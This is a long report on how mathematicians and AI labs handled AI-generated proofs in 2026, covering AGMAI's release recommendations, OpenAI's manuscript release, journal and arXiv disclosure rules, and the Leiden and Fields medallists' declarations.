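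The evidence suggests that OpenAI set the group's question without dictating its answer, since the group's first published advice began by asking OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

### The recommendations as a procedure

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, eight days after the group introduced itself. It opens by asking labs to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the advice is for labs that continue this testing.

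The group had asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, which could be less than half. Respondents were self-selected, and the survey asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details. The replies are good evidence of what concerned mathematicians wanted that week, but weaker evidence of what the profession as a whole wants.

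AGMAI's advice depends on whether anybody understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply even if an AI found the argument, including posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks. The network algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song would fall into this category.

A result that nobody yet understands needs a different procedure, even if Lean has certified it. AGMAI gives the lab these tasks:

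1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently.
2. Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction, precise statements and no private terminology.
3. Deposit the results promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. It should give each paper a permanent identifier and record later changes, and ideally let readers comment.
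4. Publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought (the text it wrote while working), the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also encourages labs to release the original output from before the clean-up.
5. Formalise the proof as far as possible, with a challenge file for comparator, and state clearly which parts have no formal proof.
6. Document how AI came to be used on each problem. For a large batch, also explain how the lab chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.
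7. Pay for the work of understanding the results, in proportion to their importance and complexity. Existing nonprofits that already distribute research money should decide who gets it, rather than the lab or AGMAI.

The first two tasks move work from mathematicians to labs. Before these rules, an outside specialist such as Miller had to notice the missing citation, and Engel had to write a clearer account of the six-dimensional sphere. AGMAI accepts that models may not do this as well as a good human author but says labs must still do their best.

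The document ends with comments on access to powerful models. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises these as a call for fair access, so that science does not become a hierarchy of those with the best tools and those without. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) read them more strongly and took AGMAI to mean that labs would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equal access to frontier models than by solving problems themselves.

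### What OpenAI released on 6 October

A week after the recommendations, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its public recommendations. Many problems have more than one manuscript, and the catalogues list each group as a family. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results rather than 372.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, together about a fifth of the release. One family concerns the old question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was five, six or seven, and the manuscript rules out five. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples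 among the 372 results (21%), which is further evidence that the pattern Gowers described in August was ending.

A "quasi-Riemann" theorem surprised number theorists most. It shows that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Kontorovich wrote that a human who proved it would get an instant Fields Medal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it six weeks later.

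Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which outsiders can buy. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many.

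On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on the faulty construction. The error concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, in a manuscript dated 18 September. It apparently went unnoticed inside the company for more than two weeks, but was caught less than a day after the manuscripts were released.

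### The October release against the recommendations

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing on models that others cannot use | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write conventional papers | Published manuscripts, and promised better exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own, with a record of changes |
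| Disclose model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Did not name the model; gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and average computing |
| Provide formal proofs | Provided Lean code for about 42% of the manuscripts at first |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000 |
| Fund understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
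| Give mathematicians fair access to models | Said it was working to release the model responsibly |

OpenAI made some progress on every recommendation except the request to stop. It made the most progress where the work took little effort or was already done. Its promises about citations and exposition are close to an admission that the October manuscripts fell short.

Citations are hard to judge across 722 manuscripts. The geometer Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said they stunned him. An author can recognise a borrowed idea in minutes, but a lab that has to find every such idea in hundreds of papers needs a much more careful method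 than asking the model that wrote them.

OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes to it. The public revision history made the sign error easy to follow, which is most of what AGMAI wanted from version records. But OpenAI controls the repository, so it decides what appears and stays there. The company said it was looking at alternatives run by the community. One candidate, ProofForum, already existed. Trombetti (2026) describes it as a site where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct and attribute AI-generated results and eventually validate them.

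Disclosure was the weakest part. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of 372 results. Most results needed only one prompt, so publishing the rest would have been easy. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the model's architecture or its training, so they could not tell whether its ability would carry over to other fields. His claim that nothing was known about the failure rate was too strong, because OpenAI did give the number of problems it had tried.

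Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives 300 formalised results among the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, or about 42%. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs, and in November Buzzard put the share at about 45%. The repository carries a warning that some of the results without a formal proof could have issues. The sign error was an issue of this sort, since Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the argument. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Someone still had to compare the Lean statements of the formalised results with the original problems, and Buzzard's later count showed that the two did not always match.

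### What 372 out of 4,000 means

OpenAI published something about 372 of the 4,000 problems it gave the model, or 9.3%. Quanta's count of 377 would make it 9.4%. This share is useful to know but easy to misread.

The share of problems fully solved is lower than 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried, and about 100 partial ones. Errors in the manuscripts without formal proofs would lower these figures further.

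The overall rate also doesn't give the chance that the model will solve some other open problem, because the rate varies with the list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. These problems may not have been the hardest, or the ranking may be poor. AGMAI has asked for the number of failures on problems of *comparable difficulty*, which would help to settle this. The total alone does not satisfy that request.

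The rate also depends on effort. Most problems got one prompt and a few hours of computing. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours and an enormous amount of computing to solve Navier–Stokes, so failures after three hours are weak evidence about what the same model could do with a hundred times as much computing.

If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results. The true figure could be lower if the model stopped early on hopeless problems, or higher if it spent longest on the ones it failed to solve. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the total cost.

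### Would the rules slow mathematics down?

Some mathematicians oppose holding back any results. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. In his view, the growth of public knowledge is what matters, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries.

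The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) took the opposite view the day after the release. AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined G. H. Hardy receiving pages of strange new formulas from the self-taught Ramanujan and asking him who had requested them. Aaronson expected that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 families, they could do many new things with them, some of practical use. He still wanted mathematicians to press the labs hard to behave better.

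It is hard to argue that most of AGMAI's procedure would slow the growth of knowledge. Its first principle is that labs should release significant results as soon as possible, and the procedure lets them publish before a formal proof is ready if waiting would cause unacceptable delay. Providing a list of prompts would not delay publication either. Juhász's objection does apply to the opening request, because a lab that stopped testing its unreleased models would produce fewer theorems, at least until it released the models.

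OpenAI defends the practice by saying that it has to evaluate its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. Open problems make good tests because their solutions can't be in the training data, unless someone solved the problem and the solution was forgotten. But a lab can also test a model on problems that people have solved but not yet published, as First Proof does. Testing ten problems at a time with 30 referees is slow, however, and gives noisy results. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much noise a lab should accept to avoid taking problems that mathematicians, especially young ones, are working on.

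One commenter on Woit's proposal pointed out that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks a person to explain where an idea came from. Another asked why mathematicians should demand more of a language model than of each other. Woit replied that mathematicians need to know how people are getting these results in order to decide how to deal with the tools, and that reproducibility was not the purpose.

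Someone who only wants to use a theorem can ignore the prompts, but Woit's reason applies to anyone trying to judge the model or trace an idea to its source.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

AGMAI has no power over any company. Before the recommendations appeared, Hairer conceded that labs could ignore them and that it would be naive to expect labs not to spin the group's statements for publicity. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared to, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

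A commenter on Woit's blog thought that mathematicians had no leverage because even a complete academic boycott would barely affect the labs' income. Another disagreed, arguing that a company will lose its customers' trust if it competes with them as soon as they find something valuable. Mathematicians also have influence because labs like to quote their praise, but this influence is limited now that Lean can certify a theorem without their endorsement.

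AHM's sharpest charge was that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the central premise of its advice. The charge is partly fair. OpenAI's announcement credits the group's recommendations and defends testing internal models, but never mentions that the group had asked OpenAI to stop. A reader of the announcement alone would think AGMAI approved of the whole exercise. However, AGMAI wrote most of its document for labs that refuse the request, so OpenAI could honestly say it had drawn on the rest of the advice.

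Hairer responds to the worry about giving OpenAI cover by arguing that refusing to talk would have been worse. Mathematicians had complained about "abject levels of scholarship" in the labs' releases, and he says they could hardly keep complaining if they declined to explain how to do better. He adds that turning OpenAI down would have let the company portray them as out of touch. The October release gives his argument some support because it reported 4,000 attempts, the sort of figure that was missing in August. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have published that figure without AGMAI.

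Public recommendations also have an advantage over private advice, because anyone can compare a release with them. TechSpot did so within a day and reported which request OpenAI had turned down.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other releases since October

Alpöge's release on 20 November did better than OpenAI's on formal proof, because its Lean code was complete, but worse on nearly everything else. It came without a paper, and so had no citations or exposition. Anthropic also disclosed less about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof than it had about the earlier result on the zeta function.

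AGMAI wants labs to release significant results as soon as possible but also to tidy them up first, and these aims conflict here. Alpöge chose to release quickly. The much shorter version of the code was ready only five days later, so a short delay would have saved the first checkers a lot of computing. A readable paper would have taken much longer, and few mathematicians would have wanted to wait for it before learning that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

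Unlike the October manuscripts, the release also named a mathematician whom readers could question. AGMAI's procedure has no category for such a case, and by its criterion the proof belongs with the results that nobody understands.

Other labs' releases in the following weeks also fell short of the recommendations. OpenAI disclosed less about its disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture than it had about its ten showcase results in October, and Google announced its Cohen–Lenstra proof without releasing the Lean code that would let others check it.

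## Disclosure, refereeing and publication of AI-assisted papers

Most mathematicians who use AI use it for papers they publish under their own names. AGMAI left such papers to the usual customs, as long as an author understands the proof and takes responsibility for it. But those customs changed during 2026. A paper in which a model found the proof of one lemma would go to arXiv, then to a journal and its referees, and any formal proof might go to Mathlib.

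### Posting the preprint

An author who is new to arXiv first needs an established arXiv author in the same field to vouch for them. Jones (2026) reports that an email address at a university or similar institution was enough until 21 January 2026.

arXiv permits AI as a tool. Authors have to report any significant use of programs that generate text, may not list such a program as an author, and each take full responsibility for the whole paper. In the example, the author has to report how the lemma was found.

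arXiv can suspend an author for a year for careless use of AI. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as a reminder to fill in real numbers. After the year, many authors must also get work through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it, typically three times. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so it makes sense to check a colleague's references too.

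Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed this policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson concedes that detection tools go out of date quickly as models improve and users adapt. The rule also catches only careless use, since a wrong proof with genuine references contains no such evidence.

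Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap" and attributes it to rising submissions and support requests. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month, staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets.

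Those figures cover every subject on arXiv. Within mathematics, Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, says combinatorics and metric geometry have been the most affected so far. Harlev's *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) estimates that such fields have almost doubled since 2025.

The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting. Only about 20,000 people submitting two papers each would match September's total. The limit will therefore reduce the total only if many papers come from people who were submitting three or more a month.

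Avasthi (2026) objects that how quickly science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, and points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. The limit matters less in mathematics than in faster-moving subjects, because few mathematicians finished 24 papers a year before AI.

### What authors disclose in practice

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wanted to know how many authors follow the reporting rule. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes opening every new submission in classical analysis (math.CA) and representation theory (math.RT) from 14 to 18 September 2026, including papers cross-listed from other fields. There were 152 papers by about 300 authors:

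| Statement in the paper | math.CA | math.RT | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last row probably understates the true share, which could be from 35%, if none of the 85 papers without a disclosure used AI for mathematics, to 91%, if all of them did. The range is wide because few people state that they did not use AI, so readers can't tell what a missing disclosure means. De Bie therefore recommends that all authors include an explicit statement, even if they used no AI.

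De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, without using AI, and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. The 33 replies were friendly, though an AI had written some of them. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next version. Others refused to name the exact model they had used. One said that AI had found a link between their doctoral thesis and a later paper that they had missed.

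These figures cover one week in two fields, shortly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, so they may not hold for mathematics in general. But the results were nearly identical in both fields, with about a third of authors reporting AI help with the mathematics itself.

### Submitting to a journal

All the journals discussed here, and the publishers' ethics guidance behind them, allow only people to be authors. They differ on what authors must declare.

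Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require an AI declaration in every manuscript. If part of the argument came from a model, the authors must explain what the model contributed and where it appears in the paper. They are also responsible for the accuracy of the citations. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of extracts from its code of ethics for journals, requires authors to name the tool and declare its use for "constructing or verifying proofs, improving language, or in any other manner".

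According to MSP's *Submission guidelines*, *Mathematica Scandinavica* lets authors correct grammar with AI without disclosing it, but "Papers largely created by AI may not be submitted to this journal." Authors must also attest that at least one of them has "read and absorbed" every work in the bibliography, a sensible precaution because models can invent references.

The rule in the American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* is dated. The society adopted a statement that the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for publishers in all subjects, issued in February 2023. The statement covers AI that helps to write a manuscript, make images or collect and analyse data. It does not list finding a proof, although an author could reasonably treat that as a kind of analysis.

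| What the author used AI for | Annals of Mathematics | London Mathematical Society | *Mathematica Scandinavica* | American Mathematical Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the English | Declare it | Declare it and name the tool | Nothing to declare | Say which tool and how |
| Proving a lemma | Describe the proof and where it is | Declare it and name the tool | Acknowledge it | No explicit rule |
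| Creating most of the paper | Allowed if human authors take full responsibility | The editor and the society decide | Not allowed | Disclose it and take full responsibility |

An author who does not yet know which journal will take the paper can meet all four sets of rules with a short statement. For the invented paper it might read:

> GPT-5.6 Sol found the proof of Lemma 3.2, which we checked and rewrote. We also used it to find the 1988 paper cited in Section 4 and to correct the English. We used no AI for the rest of the mathematics. No AI company funded this work or gave us early access to a model.

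The last sentence follows one of De Bie's recommendations. It would have been useful in several of the disputes of 2026.

The large commercial publishers are also moving toward disclosure requirements. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* ask for a separate declaration in the manuscript, and De Bie reports that Springer will make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of 2026. The International Mathematical Union has no detailed rules. Its Committee on Publishing advises member countries, and its *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP* lists only one document on AI, the Leiden Declaration, which asks authors to disclose their tools. The committee's guide to good practice for journals dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

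### What reaches the referees

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. His *On AI Disclosures* (2026) reports that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were easy to spot. One of the others received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's referees are not required to read past the first ten pages, a rule that made sense when an author who could write ten good pages could usually write the rest.

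One team admitted that it had never read the paper it submitted. It had wanted to see whether a machine-written paper would get past human referees, and planned to train its model on the referees' comments.

The London Mathematical Society forbids referees and editors from uploading a manuscript to an AI tool and treats this as misconduct. Referees may use AI only to improve the wording of a finished report, and must declare it. An author can therefore use any number of AI models to produce a long proof that the referee has to check without AI. Authors can at least check their own drafts with AI before they submit, which takes little effort. Readers checked Masullo's draft this way in November.

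In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao suggests that journals could use AI to flag submissions with missing attribution, inadequate verification or incoherent writing, much as they now screen for plagiarism. He does not think such a filter could replace referees. The London Mathematical Society's current rules would bar its editors from using one that required uploading the manuscript.

### Adding the formal proof to Mathlib

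A correct Lean proof can still be unsuitable for Mathlib. Maintainers wouldn't accept the first example in the opening section, a proof that the sum of two even whole numbers is even, because the library already has a more general version that covers many other number systems. They look for general results, and for code that fits the rest of the library and will be easy to update.

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must explain which tools they used and how, and be able to vouch for every line. The library's guide tells those who can't, "you are expecting others to do the real work for you". In March 2026 the guide also warned that code from AI tools was still far below the library's standards. The models have improved a lot since then, but maintainers still have limited time, and just under 2,000 proposed changes were already open in September 2025.

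Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library for the overflow. According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, it would be called "merely true" because it would accept any true theorem, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. This would spare the maintainers work, but someone else would have to find the useful parts later.

### Would compulsory disclosure work?

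Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to urgently require detailed disclosure, and academics to treat it as part of the research. SODA already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer considers it so vague as to be useless. Authors who broke it rarely faced any penalty, and few who followed it gave enough detail to help a referee.

More precise wording would help with the second failure but not much with the first. Authors who submit a paper they haven't read are unlikely to worry about a false declaration. Precise wording would still give editors a simpler reason to reject the paper, since showing that someone lied about using AI can be easier than finding a gap in a long proof. Kretschmer accepts that disclosure is only part of a solution.

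A stricter rule can also encourage concealment. Tao wants to avoid "at all costs" a situation in which authors use AI secretly for fear of criticism. If a journal requires disclosure and also bans papers "largely created by AI", an author who relied heavily on a model has a reason to understate its role. Authors will probably disclose AI use more honestly if doing so does not determine whether their paper is accepted.

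Even well-intentioned authors tend to be vague about their use of AI. Tao's essay discloses using it for literature search, diagrams, autocompletion and converting slides into a paper, but does not name a tool. This omission would fall short of the London Mathematical Society's rule.

### Can the authors explain the proof?

Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He regards a proof that no person can properly explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it.

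The reasoning starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Mathematicians have long measured progress by solved problems. This worked because a person who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, taught it to students and wrote it up. An AI can solve the problem without any of this happening. Tao divides the process into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, winning the community's acceptance, and absorbing the result into textbooks. Since AI speeds up the early stages most, unread proofs will pile up waiting for the later stages.

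In the spring, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, Tao said the right measure was whether someone can give a talk on a proof "and take questions". Good prose is not enough to pass this test. Tao recalls struggling as a young man through a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, and his frustrated notes in the margin show where the difficulties lay. Readers can often tell from an author's awkward passages where to slow down, and AI polishing can remove those passages. An audience can still find the difficult places by asking questions.

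Taken literally, the test would keep the proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of the journals for now, because Alpöge says he doesn't understand parts of it. This would do little harm, though it seems odd for the most important theorem of the year. The Lean code is public, so anyone can already use the theorem. The test would delay only a journal's endorsement of an explanation that doesn't yet exist.

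The test is harder to apply to proofs too large for one person to explain in full. Nobody could have explained every case in Hales's computation, though Hales could certainly have given an expert talk about the strategy. If explaining the strategy is enough, the author of a machine-written proof could pass by studying a good summary without checking the details. The test therefore works best alongside a formal proof, which covers the details that a talk leaves out. Tao also leaves open who would conduct the examination. Editors could ask for a recorded talk, which the peer-reviewed video journal *Mathematical Discourse* already publishes.

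### Checking proofs in public

ProofForum is a site where anyone can discuss and correct AI-generated results. Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, built it with friends and colleagues. He has posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions in group theory, without checking every detail. He hopes that someone who cares about one of the problems will confirm the proof, find an error or notice a useful idea in it. The site would also record failed attempts, so that researchers do not repeat the same searches.

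Trombetti would give separate credit for generating a proof, verifying it and making it readable. In Trombetti's view, someone who turns fifty machine-written pages into a clear five-page argument has made a real intellectual contribution. A Lean certificate alone is not enough, because it does not show which step might be useful elsewhere.

ProofForum's weakness is the supply of volunteers to check proofs. Mathlib's maintainers object to contributors who leave the real work to others, which is what ProofForum invites contributors to do. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has offered to check, although the problems are famous. Obscure problems will probably attract even fewer readers. Credit for checking might change this, but only if it counts in job applications.

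### Rewarding something other than being first

Harlev argues that hiring committees should say in this year's job listings which activities they expect to remain valuable, and then give those activities real weight. Harlev wants journals and prize committees to do the same with their own criteria, and leaves the choice of activities to each institution because waiting for the whole profession to agree would take too long.

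Harlev wants to solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose two students have each used AI to prove the same theorem. Each can post the proof immediately or spend three weeks making it clear. If one posts first, the careful one loses the credit, so both rush and readers get two bad papers. Harlev was in almost this situation after solving an open problem in queueing theory with AI. Three weeks of rewriting with an adviser produced a much more natural argument, but partway through Harlev began to fear that someone else would publish first.

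The same reasoning shows that an institution acting alone can do little. A student who applies to 80 departments, of which two reward good exposition, still has reason to hurry for the sake of the other 78. The first few institutions to change may do more by setting an example than by changing anyone's behaviour directly. People can also aim for exposition as a target, as Tao warns, and a committee that counts readable papers may get many fluent ones written by models. It would have to read the papers or listen to the candidate explain one.

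### When a proof can win a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions (publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance) take longer to meet than any of these rules. The two years run from publication rather than from the announcement or the Lean check. No paper on the Riemann proof exists yet for a journal to referee. Even if a journal had published the proof in January 2027, the institute could not consider it before January 2029.

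The person who finds a proof does not always have to publish it. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Perelman its Millennium Prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture after other mathematicians had published detailed accounts of his proof. The institute has since revised its rules, but the precedent matters for machine-made proofs because someone else may well write the first readable version.

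Journals' authorship rules also affect the prize. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists no human author, so the *Annals* would not accept it in that form. Named people would have to take responsibility for the mathematics, or others would have to write their own account. If Alpöge and Buckmaster's November paper is correct, the institute may have to consider two solutions, as well as the earlier work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

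The waiting period gives specialists time to find mistakes. If several kernels have checked a theorem, two years will add little certainty. The time will be more useful for working out whose ideas the proof depends on, which no kernel can check, and for producing an explanation that mathematicians can accept.

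## What mathematics is for: the declarations and the replies to them

In 2026 mathematicians argued in public about what they want from a proof once a machine can produce it. Thousands signed declarations between June and September, and several prominent people who declined to sign explained why.

### The Leiden Declaration

The first organised response began before any of the year's famous results. In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. According to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, the idea of a joint statement had come up earlier, in a pub during a conference in Cambridge. Sixteen participants spent eight months writing the statement. One of them, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Scientific American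 in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that no other text of that length had involved so much debate.

On 2 June 2026 Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They list five values and five threats, which match roughly as follows:

| What mathematicians value | What they fear from AI |
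|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why their conclusions are true | Models produce wrong arguments that look right, and reviewers cannot keep up |
| Results have named authors, who take credit and responsibility | Models reuse published work without citing it |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding favour people who have access to the tools and are willing to use them |
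| Mathematicians judge depth, difficulty and significance by shared standards | Companies announce results in press releases before specialists can assess them |
| Mathematicians develop understanding and choose their own questions | Research drifts towards questions that suit machines |

The recommendations address four groups:

- Individual mathematicians should disclose their tools, look for the sources behind a machine's ideas, and consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, even if it takes longer.
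- Mathematical organisations and nonprofit funders should write rules for publishing, oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and support research laboratories that are independent of industry.
- Governments should regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing and, as one heading puts it, "Don't believe the hype".
- Companies should meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues, and let employees speak openly about company policy.

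Alper and colleagues also explain why companies are interested in mathematics. A computer can check formal proofs without human help, so a lab can generate and check an almost unlimited number of problems and train a model on the results. Labs hope the skill will carry over to general reasoning. Ochigame objected that this training uses the work of mathematicians who never agreed to contribute to AI.

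More than 130 people had signed the declaration when it was published, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) reports more than 2,100 signatures by 11 June, and the declaration's website listed 2,616 on 19 June. Gowers did not sign and explained his position in a blog post.

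Jim Portegies, who led the drafting, planned to present the Leiden declaration at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. The declaration recommended that professional organisations prepare for major results announced by unconventional means, and three months later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

### Three more statements in six days

On 11 September, three days after that proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Their medals date from 1978 (Pierre Deligne) to 2026 (Yu Deng). Tao (2026) explains that the text came out of a week of discussions, and regrets that the medallists had no time to consult colleagues as the Leiden group had done. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

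The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding the next day, 12 September. Its organisers had begun work before the Navier–Stokes news, and say they want to protect mathematics from "the jaws of AI companies". According to its *Members* page, members publicly commit not to work with commercial AI companies, including by giving advice or publicity, and not to publish texts generated by AI models, including referee reports and lecture notes. They can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members do not use AI to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions.

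The page listed 808 members on 8 October, of whom 532 had joined the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) gives 1,008 members and 654 in the caucus for 21 October. These numbers are much smaller than the medallists' 7,200, but membership requires more than a signature does. The ban on advising companies seems to exclude anyone who does AGMAI's kind of work. Martin Hairer instead signed the medallists' declaration and then joined AGMAI, which introduced itself ten days later.

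The fourth statement concerned humanity's survival rather than mathematics. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) explains that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype or as companies protecting their interests, but mathematicians can see for themselves how fast the systems are improving. This gives them more authority on the speed of progress than on whether it will end in catastrophe. Fellows who had collaborated with the AI industry could not sign, which made the letter harder to dismiss but excluded some of the people who know the industry best.

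### The medallists' argument

The medallists' case rests on four claims:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for measuring progress towards it.
3. Producing answers faster and faster could damage the conditions in which understanding grows.
4. AI companies treat mathematical problems as benchmarks, which pushes them to produce answers as fast as they can.

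The medallists conclude that the goals of the companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They do not call for a ban on AI, and write that it could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study. In their view, the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

### Is understanding the main goal?

Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had already made the first claim in June, when IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quoted him as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he disagrees with this claim, and that this was perhaps his main reason for not signing. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He is one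 of the problem-solvers, and he does not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

Gowers does agree that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with whether two successive cubes can differ by a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of other powers also ends in a constant. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he met them at school.

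The medallists' argument would lose little without the word "primary". It requires only that many mathematicians want understanding and that the labs' releases neglect it. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. Problem-solvers may lose more than others, because machines are taking over the part of the work they enjoy. Gowers's research group in Cambridge tried to make computers find proofs by studying how people do it, and language models have removed one of the group's main motivations by succeeding without that knowledge.

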